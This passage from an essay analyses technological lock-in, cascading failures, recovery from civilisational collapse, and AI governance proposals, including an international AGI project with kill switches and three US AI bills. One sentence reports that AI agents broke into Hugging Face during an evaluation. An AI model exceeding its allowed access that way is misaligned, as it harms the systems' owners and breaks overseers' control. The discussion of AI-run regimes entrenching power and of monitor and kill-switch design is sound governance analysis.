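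Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the ratchet could work without a would-be dictator. If AGI speeds up research and politics, it may also speed up wars and shifts of power, so that people live through many upheavals in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their own lives might then have to make society far more stable than it is now, for instance through central enforcement of treaties and constant vetting of essential AI systems. Once that system was in place, making it last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort. This is speculation, but the American tax deductions show the same pattern on a small scale, since most of the effort went into setting up the system.

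### When a crisis reopens a settled question

In political science, a critical juncture is a fairly short period in which people's choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects. Outside these periods, institutions limit what anyone can change. A crisis can create a critical juncture by weakening whatever reinforced the old arrangement.

Arthur's model of competing vans shows how large a crisis must be to break lock-in. Suppose there are 100 electric vans and 40 petrol ones. Electric leads by 60, far beyond the lead of 11 at which every firm buys electric. If a flood destroys half of each type, 50 and 20 remain. The lead is still 30, so every firm keeps buying electric. If the flood destroys 90% of each, 10 and 4 remain, the lead is only 6, and country firms go back to buying petrol. Either type can now win, but electric still has a 77% chance. A severe crisis can therefore break lock-in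 without giving the alternatives an equal chance.

The Great Depression hit the United States and Germany about equally hard, with unemployment reaching roughly 25% in the United States and 30% in Germany. The United States adopted the New Deal, a programme of public works, bank regulation and state pensions, and kept holding elections on schedule, while Germany became a dictatorship.

Part of the difference lay in the institutions each country had when the crisis came. German governments had lacked a stable majority since 1930 and had ruled largely by presidential emergency decree, so when Hitler took office, ruling by decree was already legal and routine. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, a decree suspended civil liberties, and it stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. President Roosevelt also asked for broad powers in 1933, but in 1935 the Supreme Court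 struck down one of his main economic laws and he accepted the ruling. Germany had also lost a war and had been a democracy for barely 14 years, so we can't tell from comparing these two countries which of their many differences was decisive.

Historians make a similar comparison about the Black Death. The plague left landlords across Europe short of workers. In England, peasants used the shortage to bargain for better terms, and serfdom had largely died out by about 1500. In much of eastern Europe, where towns were weaker and landlords better organised, nobles eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land.

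Many crises leave lock-in intact. The 2008 financial crisis discredited the largest American banks, but several came out of it larger because the quickest way to rescue a failing bank was to have a bigger one buy it. Anyone who studies only the crises followed by great changes will overestimate how often crises break lock-in. Historians usually recognise a critical juncture from what came afterwards, so the idea is much better at explaining the past than at predicting the effects of the next crisis.

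The kind of disaster that some people hope will alert the world to the dangers of AI could weaken the interests that oppose regulation, or it could give emergency control of AI to whoever is in office. Which happens probably depends a lot on the plans, laws and organisations that exist beforehand.

### Known flaws that stay in place

Lock-in can also help cause a crisis. As more systems come to depend on one component, its failure does more damage, and as rival components disappear, there are fewer backups to contain that failure. Lock-in may also prevent people from removing a flaw they have known about for decades.

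Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, to exchange routes for traffic. In the protocol's original form, a network accepts whatever route its neighbour announces. Engineers had understood this weakness for years before February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked to a larger network, which passed it on, and YouTube became unreachable from much of the world for about two hours.

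Network operators couldn't replace the internet's routing protocol on their own, because each network has to use the same protocol as its neighbours. A partial fix lets the owners of addresses publish certificates that show which networks may announce those addresses. But a certificate protects its owner only if other networks check it, so early adopters gained little. By 2024, about half of the world's routes had a certificate.

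A simple example shows why owners tolerate such flaws. Suppose a shared component has a 5% chance each year of a failure that would do £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is £500 million a year, so replacing the component for £2 billion would pay for itself in four years. But suppose a hundred firms split that cost equally, at £20 million each, and nine-tenths of the damage would fall on their customers. Each firm would then save an expected £500,000 a year and take 40 years to recover its money. So no firm replaces the component, and the damage from an eventual failure grows with each new customer.

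The year 2000 problem is a counterexample. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. The flaw was widespread, some of the code was decades old, and repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Owners made the repairs anyway, and little went wrong on 1 January. Little also went wrong in some countries that spent far less, so part of the money was probably wasted. Everybody knew the date of the failure, and an owner who fixed a payroll system protected that system whether or not others fixed theirs. Most flaws in shared technology have neither advantage. The world's reliance on Taiwanese chip factories, for example, is well known, but nobody knows when or whether it will cause a disaster.

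### Could the world recover from a collapse?

If a cascade made civilisation collapse and it never recovered, that would be lock-in in the most literal sense. Past disasters give some reason to doubt that this would happen. *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) notes that the great bubonic plagues killed between 25% and 50% of people in the regions they struck, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. The influenza pandemic of 1918 infected about a third of the world's population and killed between 3% and 6%. But the most important case is the destruction of industry everywhere, and neither disaster caused that.

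Luisa Rodriguez examined that case in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, including food, water and power, failing at the same time for more than six months. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and the infrastructure survived. She considers it fairly unlikely even if a war darkened the sky and killed 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000 alive. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

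Survivors could live on existing stocks for between a year and a decade while they learned to feed themselves, but they might not learn in time. In the nineteenth century, more than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt like the local Inuit, who lived well there. However, one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers and already know how to grow their own food.

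Her strongest argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people remain in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are correlated. One way to include this is to write

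P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ,

where P is the chance that every group dies out, c is the chance of a shock that kills them all, q is each group's chance of dying out otherwise, and n is the number of groups. If c is 5%, P is just over 5%, and splitting the survivors into more groups barely changes it. A long global winter could be such a shock. Rodriguez finds it hard to imagine any catastrophe that would affect every region equally, which is a good reason to expect c to be small but not zero.

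Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. In a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considered whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild an industrial society. People have lost important skills before. Islanders in part of Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans mostly lost the art of making concrete for well over a thousand years, though concrete structures such as the Colosseum still stood. Neither group had anything like today's 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of these in countries that have very dry regions, where books last longest, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Survivors could learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry from books, though books are a poor way to learn surgery.

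Fuel may be a harder problem, because industrial countries have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. *Irrecoverable collapse* calls these fuels a one-time endowment and argues that a society could not industrialise again along the same path. According to MacAskill, Dartnell (2015) concluded in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* that rebuilding without any fossil fuels would be difficult. Rodriguez is more optimistic that a society could recover from a single collapse. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850, and charcoal could replace some coal. She is much less sure that there would be enough fuel to recover from several collapses.

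Industrialization might also have been a lucky accident. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Ideas and goods already moved so freely by then that the first success may have spread before anyone else could industrialize independently, so this single case is weak evidence of how likely a repeat would be.

Rodriguez guesses that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years and puts its probability between 97% and 99.99%. The probability is high mostly because she assumes that people will eventually recover unless a natural disaster kills them first, a risk she estimates at one in 870,000 a year. The figures therefore measure the risk of extinction before recovery but don't measure the risk that a society stays stuck permanently. When Rodriguez released the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said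 she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

*How long until recovery after collapse?* adds that recovery depends on how far a society falls. Losing electricity is a much smaller setback than losing agriculture. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* emphasises that the number of collapses also matters. If the chance of recovering from each collapse is 90%, the chance of recovering from five in a row is about 59%.

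In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely, even after the loss of 99% of humanity. In his later Forethought essay, he thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation.

On this evidence, a single collapse that left millions of people alive would probably not be permanent, unless it also ruined the climate for farming. These estimates don't cover what kind of society would emerge. Survivors might rebuild power stations long before they rebuilt courts and free elections, and whoever controlled the first working factories could have an enormous lead over everyone else. The economy could therefore recover fully while a bad regime became permanent.

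### Would an AI-run regime survive a cascade?

If crises can break lock-in, a regime run by AI would have to survive every crisis to last. Finnveden and colleagues think it could. Natural disasters severe enough to threaten it are rare, and most endanger civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops. AI systems that ran on nuclear power or large stores of fuel wouldn't need crops, and no biological pandemic could infect them.

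The regime would also keep copies of its AI systems, data and equipment across the Earth and eventually across space, and replace any that were lost. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that independent failures "can't be assumed" for large shocks, but argue that only a global catastrophe or deliberate attack could destroy copies spread so widely.

Distance is a good defence against meteors and earthquakes, because their effects weaken farther away, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that every copy of a system contains. When CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update, being far from London did not make computers in Sydney any safer.

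The formula for the scattered survivors also applies here. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies, and each has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If these losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in ten billion. Now add a 0.1% yearly chance that some shared flaw disables every copy. The total risk becomes 0.1%, and it stays there even if the regime keeps ten thousand copies. To last a million years on average, the regime would need to cut that risk a thousandfold, to about one in a million a year.

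Finnveden and colleagues consider some failures of this kind, including bugs that copy themselves from one system to another. They argue that these bugs are unlikely to evolve as biological viruses do, because the AI systems would be so similar and error correction would remove random mutations. But the same similarity means that a bug that works against one copy probably works against all of them. They say their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need concerns cybersecurity, since a hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world but would not in a decentralised one.

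The regime's other safeguards work less well against a shared flaw than against drift. Resetting an AI system to an earlier state removes anything it has picked up since, but restores any flaw it had at the start. Supervisors that are copies of the same system may miss the flaw because they have it too. Keeping some old copies switched off would let the regime undo a bad update, but those copies would share any weakness in the original design.

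A more promising defence is to use several AI systems of different designs, though these may still share flaws. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Different designs would still share fewer flaws than identical copies. But they would also be more likely to disagree about what the regime's values require, and a regime that wants to fix its values forever has a reason to avoid such disagreement.

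The regime's best reply is probably that it could use its AI to find and repair flaws. If it had stopped developing new technology, its software would rarely change, and each flaw it repaired would stay fixed. The yearly risk might then fall towards zero. But AI systems that share a blind spot may never find the flaws within it, and each repair could itself go wrong everywhere at once. It is also unclear how anyone could confirm a risk of one in a million a year without waiting a very long time.

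So geographic spread doesn't answer the objection, and the claim that a dominant regime could last for millions of years is less secure than Finnveden and colleagues suggest. A regime that lasted only a few centuries would still be a disaster for everyone who lived under it. A regime might also survive a failure of all its copies if the systems restarted within a day, before anyone could organise.

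If the AI systems didn't restart, people would be free of the regime but might have no food or electricity, because AI had been producing both. Today one to two billion people know how to grow their own food, but after several generations of automation, almost no one might still know how.

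## Governing AI against both cascades and lock-in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Some doctors objected almost immediately, but researchers took about fifty years to show how much damage small doses did to children. By then refineries and engines relied on the additive. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it from road vehicles only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

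Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choices whose mistakes show up soon and are easy to fix. This advice is more useful against lock-in than against cascades, because a cascade can be over before anyone has corrected anything. But protecting against cascades requires less foresight. A backup generator, for example, helps regardless of what cut the power.

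### Limiting how far a failure spreads

Keeping systems apart helps stop a failure in one from spreading to the others, but it also limits the help they can give each other. Most of Texas has its own electricity grid, with only small links to the rest of the country, so blackouts elsewhere can hardly reach it. In February 2021 a severe freeze disabled Texan power stations and the gas supplies that fed them. Operators had to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, while the links could bring in little more than 1,000. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. El Paso, which belongs to the western grid, had few outages, though it had also prepared better for cold weather.

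Using several suppliers limits the damage from a shared flaw. France built its nuclear reactors to a few standard designs, which saved money and simplified training. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one reactor, and the operator had to shut down others of similar design to check them. French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than thirty years.

Suppose a country's hospitals all use one AI supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of a week-long failure. If the hospitals split equally among three such suppliers, they lose the same amount of service on average. Failures happen about three times as often, but each affects a third of the hospitals. All three could still fail together, because models from different developers share many errors. Nurses who change hospitals would also have to learn a new system.

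Reserves absorb a loss before it reaches anyone else. Before 2008, international rules let a bank hold as little as £2 of its shareholders' money for every £100 of assets, weighted by risk. Later rules raised this to £7, including a buffer of £2.50 that a bank may use in bad times. Large banks kept lending when Covid struck in 2020, although governments and central banks also gave the economy enormous support. But many banks were reluctant to use the buffer because they feared how investors would react. Reserves are expensive because they sit idle most of the time, and they do little good if people are afraid to use them. A hospital's reserve might be staff who can schedule beds by hand and a manager with clear permission to tell them to start.

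Automatic stops interrupt processes that move too fast for people to stop. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But in January 2016 China introduced a rule that ended trading for the day if shares fell by 7%, and investors rushed to sell before the market closed, which helped to trigger the closure. This happened twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. An automatic stop can therefore speed up a cascade if people see it coming. It is also unsafe for services that can't be interrupted, such as intensive care.

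Regulators use stress tests to find weaknesses before a crisis. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against a deep recession and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion, which helped restore confidence in the banks. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test that concentrated on losses, but it needed a rescue that October after other lenders stopped funding it. Tests take time and money, and a pass can create false confidence about dangers outside the scenario. A test of AI dependence should include one scenario in which a provider disappears and another in which a provider's models keep running but give subtly wrong answers.

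### Keeping a way out

When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to remove it. *How to make the future better* recommends that any major new institution for governing superintelligence should need reauthorisation after a fixed period. But renewal can become routine. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident, was supposed to last ten years. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

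Useful rules can also expire by accident. In the autumn of 2025, a US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks. It had support in both parties, but Congress was deadlocked over the budget.

A scheduled review makes someone check a rule but leaves it in force unless they decide otherwise. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, limits what network companies may charge and resets the limits periodically. In 2013 it lengthened the time between resets from five years to eight to encourage long-term planning. Some of its assumptions about costs proved too generous, and the companies earned more than it had expected. In 2021 it returned to five years. Frequent reviews catch such mistakes sooner, but each one takes years of preparation and gives the companies another chance to lobby.

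Exit rights let customers leave a supplier without waiting for a general reform. Since 2013 British banks have had to move a customer's current account within seven working days and redirect the payments automatically. Yet in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3% of personal customers switched bank in a year. For AI, an exit right might include a usable copy of the customer's records and a year's notice before a supplier withdraws a model. Suppliers would probably charge more to cover the cost. Such a right is most useful to customers who have another supplier to move to, so it works best alongside measures that keep rival suppliers in business.

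Dividing control among several bodies prevents any one of them from entrenching a mistake alone, and leaves the others free to try something different. But it can make a crisis worse. In 2007 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for Britain's financial stability. When the bank Northern Rock ran short of funding, customers queued to withdraw their money. A parliamentary committee later criticised the three authorities' lack of clear leadership.

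### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a government is considering an AI rule that it thinks has a 60% chance of being right. The rule is worth 10 if right and −20 if wrong, and having no rule is worth 0. If the rule is permanent, its expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so the government should do without it. Now suppose that a review costs 1 and would limit the loss from a wrong rule to 3. The expected value becomes

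0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 3.8.

The rule is now worth having, even though the government knows no more than it did before. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a weaker argument for waiting than it may seem, as long as a mistaken rule is still easy to undo when the review takes place.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A company that dislikes the rule might persuade them to repeal it even if the rule is right, which would cut its value from 10 to 2. If the chance of this is q, the expected value is 3.8 − 4.8q. The rule is then better than no rule only while q is below about 79%, so with these numbers even a rather unreliable review is worth having.

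A permanent rule makes sense when the government is very confident that the rule is right. If reviewers would never repeal a good rule, permanence is better than allowing review only when the chance that the rule is right exceeds 94%. If they would repeal a good rule a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 84%. So there is a reasonable case for permanently banning AI systems that are secretly loyal to one politician, since it is hard to imagine regretting the ban, and politicians who would benefit from such systems could lobby to lift it. The case is much weaker for permanently setting the amount of computing power above which a model needs testing, because that number will probably be out of date within a few years.

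A late review may be useless. Suppose reviewers never repeal a good rule, but each year of delay adds 2 to the loss from a wrong one, because more people come to depend on it. After five years, the loss is 13 instead of 3, and the expected value falls from 3.8 to −0.2.

### One controller or several

Central control is the hardest measure to judge, because it can protect against cascades while making lock-in more likely. A single body that oversaw every large AI system could notice the same fault in several systems and halt them all. But if that body had replaced or banned its rivals, there might be nobody left with the expertise to find its mistakes or the power to correct them.

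Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18% a year. Replacing them with a single, well-run project might reduce that to 2%. But if the project also has a 1% chance per year of falling under the control of people who will never give it up, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 40%. If better safeguards reduce that yearly risk to 0.01%, the fifty-year risk falls to about 0.5%. The choice between many developers and one project therefore depends heavily on how well the project's safeguards would work once it had become very powerful, which nobody has tested.

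### An international project to build AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes safeguards of this kind in unusual detail. It models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that several governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

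The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Members would agree not to train models using more than a set number of operations (initially 10^27) outside the project without its permission. Other countries, including China, could join, and those that stayed out but kept to the limit would still receive access to AI services and some of the profits.

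The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include what values the AI should have, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself. The nine founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without any other country.

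Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23% on offer and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68%, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The separate vote among founders would then be the main restraint on it.

Other safeguards are physical. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from taking control of the project after it has built AGI.

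Kill switches also protect against cascades, but a mistaken shutdown could cause one. If each of the nine governments could use them alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 9% a year. When one happened, hospitals and banks in every member country might depend on the project's AI and fail together. Requiring several governments to agree would make mistakes rarer but emergency shutdowns slower. The project's monopoly would increase the damage from a shutdown by leaving customers few independent models to fall back on.

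To avoid lock-in, the draft treaty is explicitly interim and requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also began with interim agreements, under which an American company initially held 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40%. This is a rare example of a dominant country giving up control roughly on schedule.

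AGI is a much harder case than satellites because it could give one project far more power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever runs the first AGI project could decide what its systems obey, and that rapid progress might then give the project such a lead that it became the world's government in practice. The draft's deadline for a new arrangement could fall up to five years after AGI, when the other members might have nothing left to bargain with, and the draft sets no penalty for missing it. An expiry date protects people only if somebody can still enforce it when it arrives, so this one would be more convincing if it came before AGI and if the project had to stop when members failed to agree.

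### Critics and alternatives

Forethought has also published one of the strongest arguments against centralisation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Rival developers have the skill to detect misconduct in one another's systems and a motive to expose it, and they compete to sell access to their best models. A single project could promise outside scrutiny and wide access, but its leaders could reverse those policies, whereas companies with competitors must keep their customers to stay in business. The paper also argues that a merger might provoke China to speed up and to try harder to steal the models.

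The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The case for the 2026 plan is strongest when the alternative is a project run by the United States alone, which would have most of the same dangers and fewer checks. The case is weaker when the alternative is several well-regulated companies, and Forethought lists concentration of power and poor decisions among its hesitations. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as research the organization doesn't currently plan to continue.

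*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. The concession is serious because a single careless developer could start a disaster.

Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) proposed a multinational AGI consortium and a global limit on the computing power used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. A halt has a clear advantage against lock-in because governments can lift it later, whereas they may be unable to undo the creation of superintelligence. But it would need inspectors with wide powers, and they might keep those powers after they are no longer needed.

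In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies with shareholders around the world, within a framework set by government. This could spread ownership widely without creating a new international body. But a few large investors or one host government might still control a company with many thousands of shareholders.

### A convention at the right moment

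The same Forethought series includes a plan for a global convention, which addresses Collingridge's dilemma by choosing in advance when to make decisions. When AI crossed an agreed capability threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month. Governments would then meet to draft treaties on the problems that very rapid progress could bring, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space.

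Waiting for the threshold would give governments better evidence than they have now, and better AI to help them analyse it. If the threshold came early enough, no country would yet be too powerful to bargain with. But the window is narrow, and a panel of experts would have to recognise it while companies and governments argued about whether it had arrived. Forethought itself considers it unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

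A month is also very little time to write rules that could last for generations. Delegates could draft much of the text beforehand, but the most contentious questions would probably remain. Emergency decisions often outlive the emergency, so the safest first treaty might be a short one that extended the pause and postponed irreversible steps, such as permanent claims to space. Countries could then settle the rest over several years. The pause would need to cover rivals too, because otherwise an American lead of less than a month would disappear before the delegates finished.

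### Three bills before the US Congress

National laws are closer to taking effect than either international plan, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of its three main bills on advanced AI. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how quickly the government could act and in how much it could change without a new law.

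The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary power to order emergency halts. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would roughly quadruple in that time. The government could therefore stop a model in a crisis well before it had its own evaluators inside the companies to warn of one.

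Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A regulator could then block a release without having to show there was an emergency. Approval at release is less useful against dangers that arise earlier. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation. SAFE would require tests before a company used a model internally as well.

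Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version already included an emergency power. That version also gave the regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This definition suits sudden disasters but would miss harms that accumulate through thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

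SAFE is probably the easiest of the three to adjust once it is in force. It would let the government's AI standards centre limit how fast a developer's models may improve and decide how much human oversight they need. The centre could revise those requirements as new evidence arrived. Under MONITOR, each approval concerns a particular model, so one bad decision need not bind the next. FRONTIER sets no binding standards, so there would be less to undo if Congress has misjudged the risk, but adding such standards would probably take another law.

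Passing another law could take a long time. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A weak first law might also reduce the pressure for a stronger one, as Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. The European Union changed its AI Act quickly, but mainly to delay it, and delaying a law is much easier than adding new duties to it.

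Giving regulators more freedom to revise rules would solve part of this problem, but a future administration could use the same freedom to weaken them. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, far sooner than any of the bills could require it, but a later president could probably withdraw such an order just as quickly. Congress could sensibly compromise by writing into law the duty to test models and publish the results, while letting regulators update the tests.

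The states offer another way to correct a federal mistake. In June a House draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In September a coalition asked the Senate to set a minimum standard and let states go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Companies may therefore have to follow several sets of rules, but Congress can compare how they work, and one state's experiment is much easier to abandon than a national law.

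Hashim and colleagues mention no expiry date or compulsory review in any of the three bills. Jacobs promises in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that SAFE can adapt as the technology changes. A date on which someone has to check whether it has adapted would be a stronger guarantee. Sponsors could still add one, because this Congress ends in early January and they will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next.

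They could also say more about how an emergency halt would work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that officials may not know what evidence justifies a shutdown, who may order it, or whether the procedure works. Customers also need to prepare, because a halt would cut off everyone who relied on the model at once. Before anyone uses the power, regulators should find out which essential services rely on each model and make those services practise running without it.
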